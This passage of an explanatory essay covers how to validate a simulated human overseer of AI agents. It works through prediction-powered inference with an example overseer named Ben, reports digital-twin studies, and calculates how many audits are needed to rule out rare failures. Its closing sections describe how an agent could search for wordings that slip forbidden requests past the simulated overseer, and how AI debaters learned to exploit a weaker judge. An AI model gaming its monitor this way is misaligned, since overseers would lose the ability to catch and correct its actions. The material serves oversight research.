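A simulation that fails these tests can still be useful for measuring an average. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do it without any assumption about how good the predictions are. The simulation judges a large set of cases. The real person judges a small random sample, the simulation judges that sample too, and the difference between them corrects the large set:

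corrected average = simulated average on the large set − average of (simulated − real) on the small set

Suppose a company wants to know what share of an AI agent's requests Ben would approve. The simulated Ben judges 10,000 requests and approves 70%. Both the real Ben and the simulation then judge 200 other requests, drawn at random from the same source. The real Ben approves 116 (58%) and the simulation approves 138 (69%), so the simulation's rate is 11 points too high. Subtracting 11 points from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 59%.

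The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(s_d²/n + s_f²/N)

where s_d² is the variance of the difference between simulated and real answers, s_f² is the variance of the simulated answers, and n and N are the sizes of the small and large sets. If Ben and the simulation disagree on 30 of the 200 requests, the margin is 5.2 points. Ben's 200 answers alone would give 6.8 points, and he would have to judge about 340 requests to do as well without the simulation.

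If they disagreed on 60 requests instead, the corrected estimate would still be 59%, but the margin would be 7.5 points, wider than the margin from Ben's answers alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the simulated answers less weight when they are less accurate. In this example the best weight is about 0.4, which reduces the margin to 6.4 points.

The correction applies only to the average. The company learns that Ben would approve about 59% of requests, but not which of the simulation's approvals he would have refused. It can use this method to monitor an agent's overall behavior, but not to decide individual requests, as an overseer must.

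#### How much human work do digital twins save?

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied this standard to digital twins. They asked whether a study could replace some of its participants with twins and still be as precise as the full study, a property they call statistical substitutability. To replace a given share of the people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones must exceed the square root of that share, even with unlimited simulated answers. The threshold is about 0.32 for replacing 10% of the people and 0.71 for replacing half.

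Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 experiments from Toubia and colleagues' survey, each comparing two versions of a question. Within each version, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers had a median of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.26. They then hid 10% of the human answers and tried to make up for them with twins, repeating this 500 times for each experiment. The twins never made up for the missing answers at the survey's actual sample sizes.

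The twins could resemble people on average without matching them individually. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects decisions, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins, but the correlation between people and their twins was only 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

Wang and colleagues also tried a more favorable case, a survey of how American Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where knowing someone's party should help. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22. Real answers greatly reduced the models' bias, and 500 of them cut GPT-4.1-mini's average error from 47 points to 3.5. But estimates that combined the models' predictions with human answers were often less precise than estimates from the human answers alone. Wang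 and colleagues conclude that resembling human behavior is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing the number of people a study needs.

A simulated overseer may have a higher correlation than this, because those correlations compare different people answering the same question. In the example with Ben, one person judges many different requests, so predicting which ones most people would refuse also raises the correlation, which is 0.70.

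### Ruling out rare failures

A test with 100 cases says very little about rare mistakes. If a simulation fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that n random audits find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 audits with no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 audits without a failure, or about 47,000 if one of them finds a failure. If each audit takes an hour, 30,000 audits would take one person about 15 years of full-time work. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a simulation that makes a million judgments would fail about 100 times.

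Human inconsistency makes this harder. If the real Ben makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 clear-cut cases, he will disagree with a flawless simulation about 30 times in 30,000 audits. The developer shouldn't ignore these disagreements or automatically count them as failures, but can show each disputed case to Ben again on another day, and to other people. This adds little work because there are so few disputed cases.

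Choosing audits by category can also help. If 1% of requests involve customer data, 30,000 random audits include only about 300 of them, and finding no failures in those 300 shows only that their failure rate is below 1%. Another 2,700 audits of such requests, also with no failures, would lower that limit to 0.1%.

### What random audits miss

These calculations hold only if future cases resemble the audited ones. A model's performance can change sharply even between closely related questions. When Calderon and colleagues had models assess photographs of skin lesions, every model they tried passed the test on questions about color but did poorly on questions about shape. Corrections can also fail to carry over from one group of people to another. Wang and colleagues used Llama 4 Scout's error on one group to correct its predictions for another. When the model was given only people's party,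 this moved the results further from the human reference. A company that gives its agent a new kind of task therefore needs new audits.

Random audits are weaker still against an AI that looks for the simulation's mistakes. If one wording in 10,000 gets a forbidden request approved, an agent that tries 30,000 random wordings has a 95% chance of finding one, and a clever agent would need far fewer. In an experiment cited by Carro and colleagues, AI debaters trained with a weaker model as the judge learned to exploit that judge. The developer can audit the requests the agent produces after training and have people or other AI systems search for weaknesses. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the searchers are as good as the agent at finding weaknesses, and it gives no limit like 3/n.

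A simulated overseer is hardest to test on questions that the real person can't answer. If Ben can't tell whether a huge software update is safe, his answer can't be used to judge the simulation's. In imitative amplification, the developer can partly get around this by asking the real Ben small questions picked at random from the tree. That tests the simulated Bens individually, but not whether splitting up the question led to the right conclusion.

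To test the conclusion itself, the developer can use questions that are too hard for the judge but whose answers someone else knows. Carro and colleagues did this with 100 pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar technology. The developer can then give real and simulated judges the same questions and score both against the known answers. These tests are limited to questions that the best available experts can answer. A developer who wants oversight on harder questions has to assume that the simulation won't start to fail on them.
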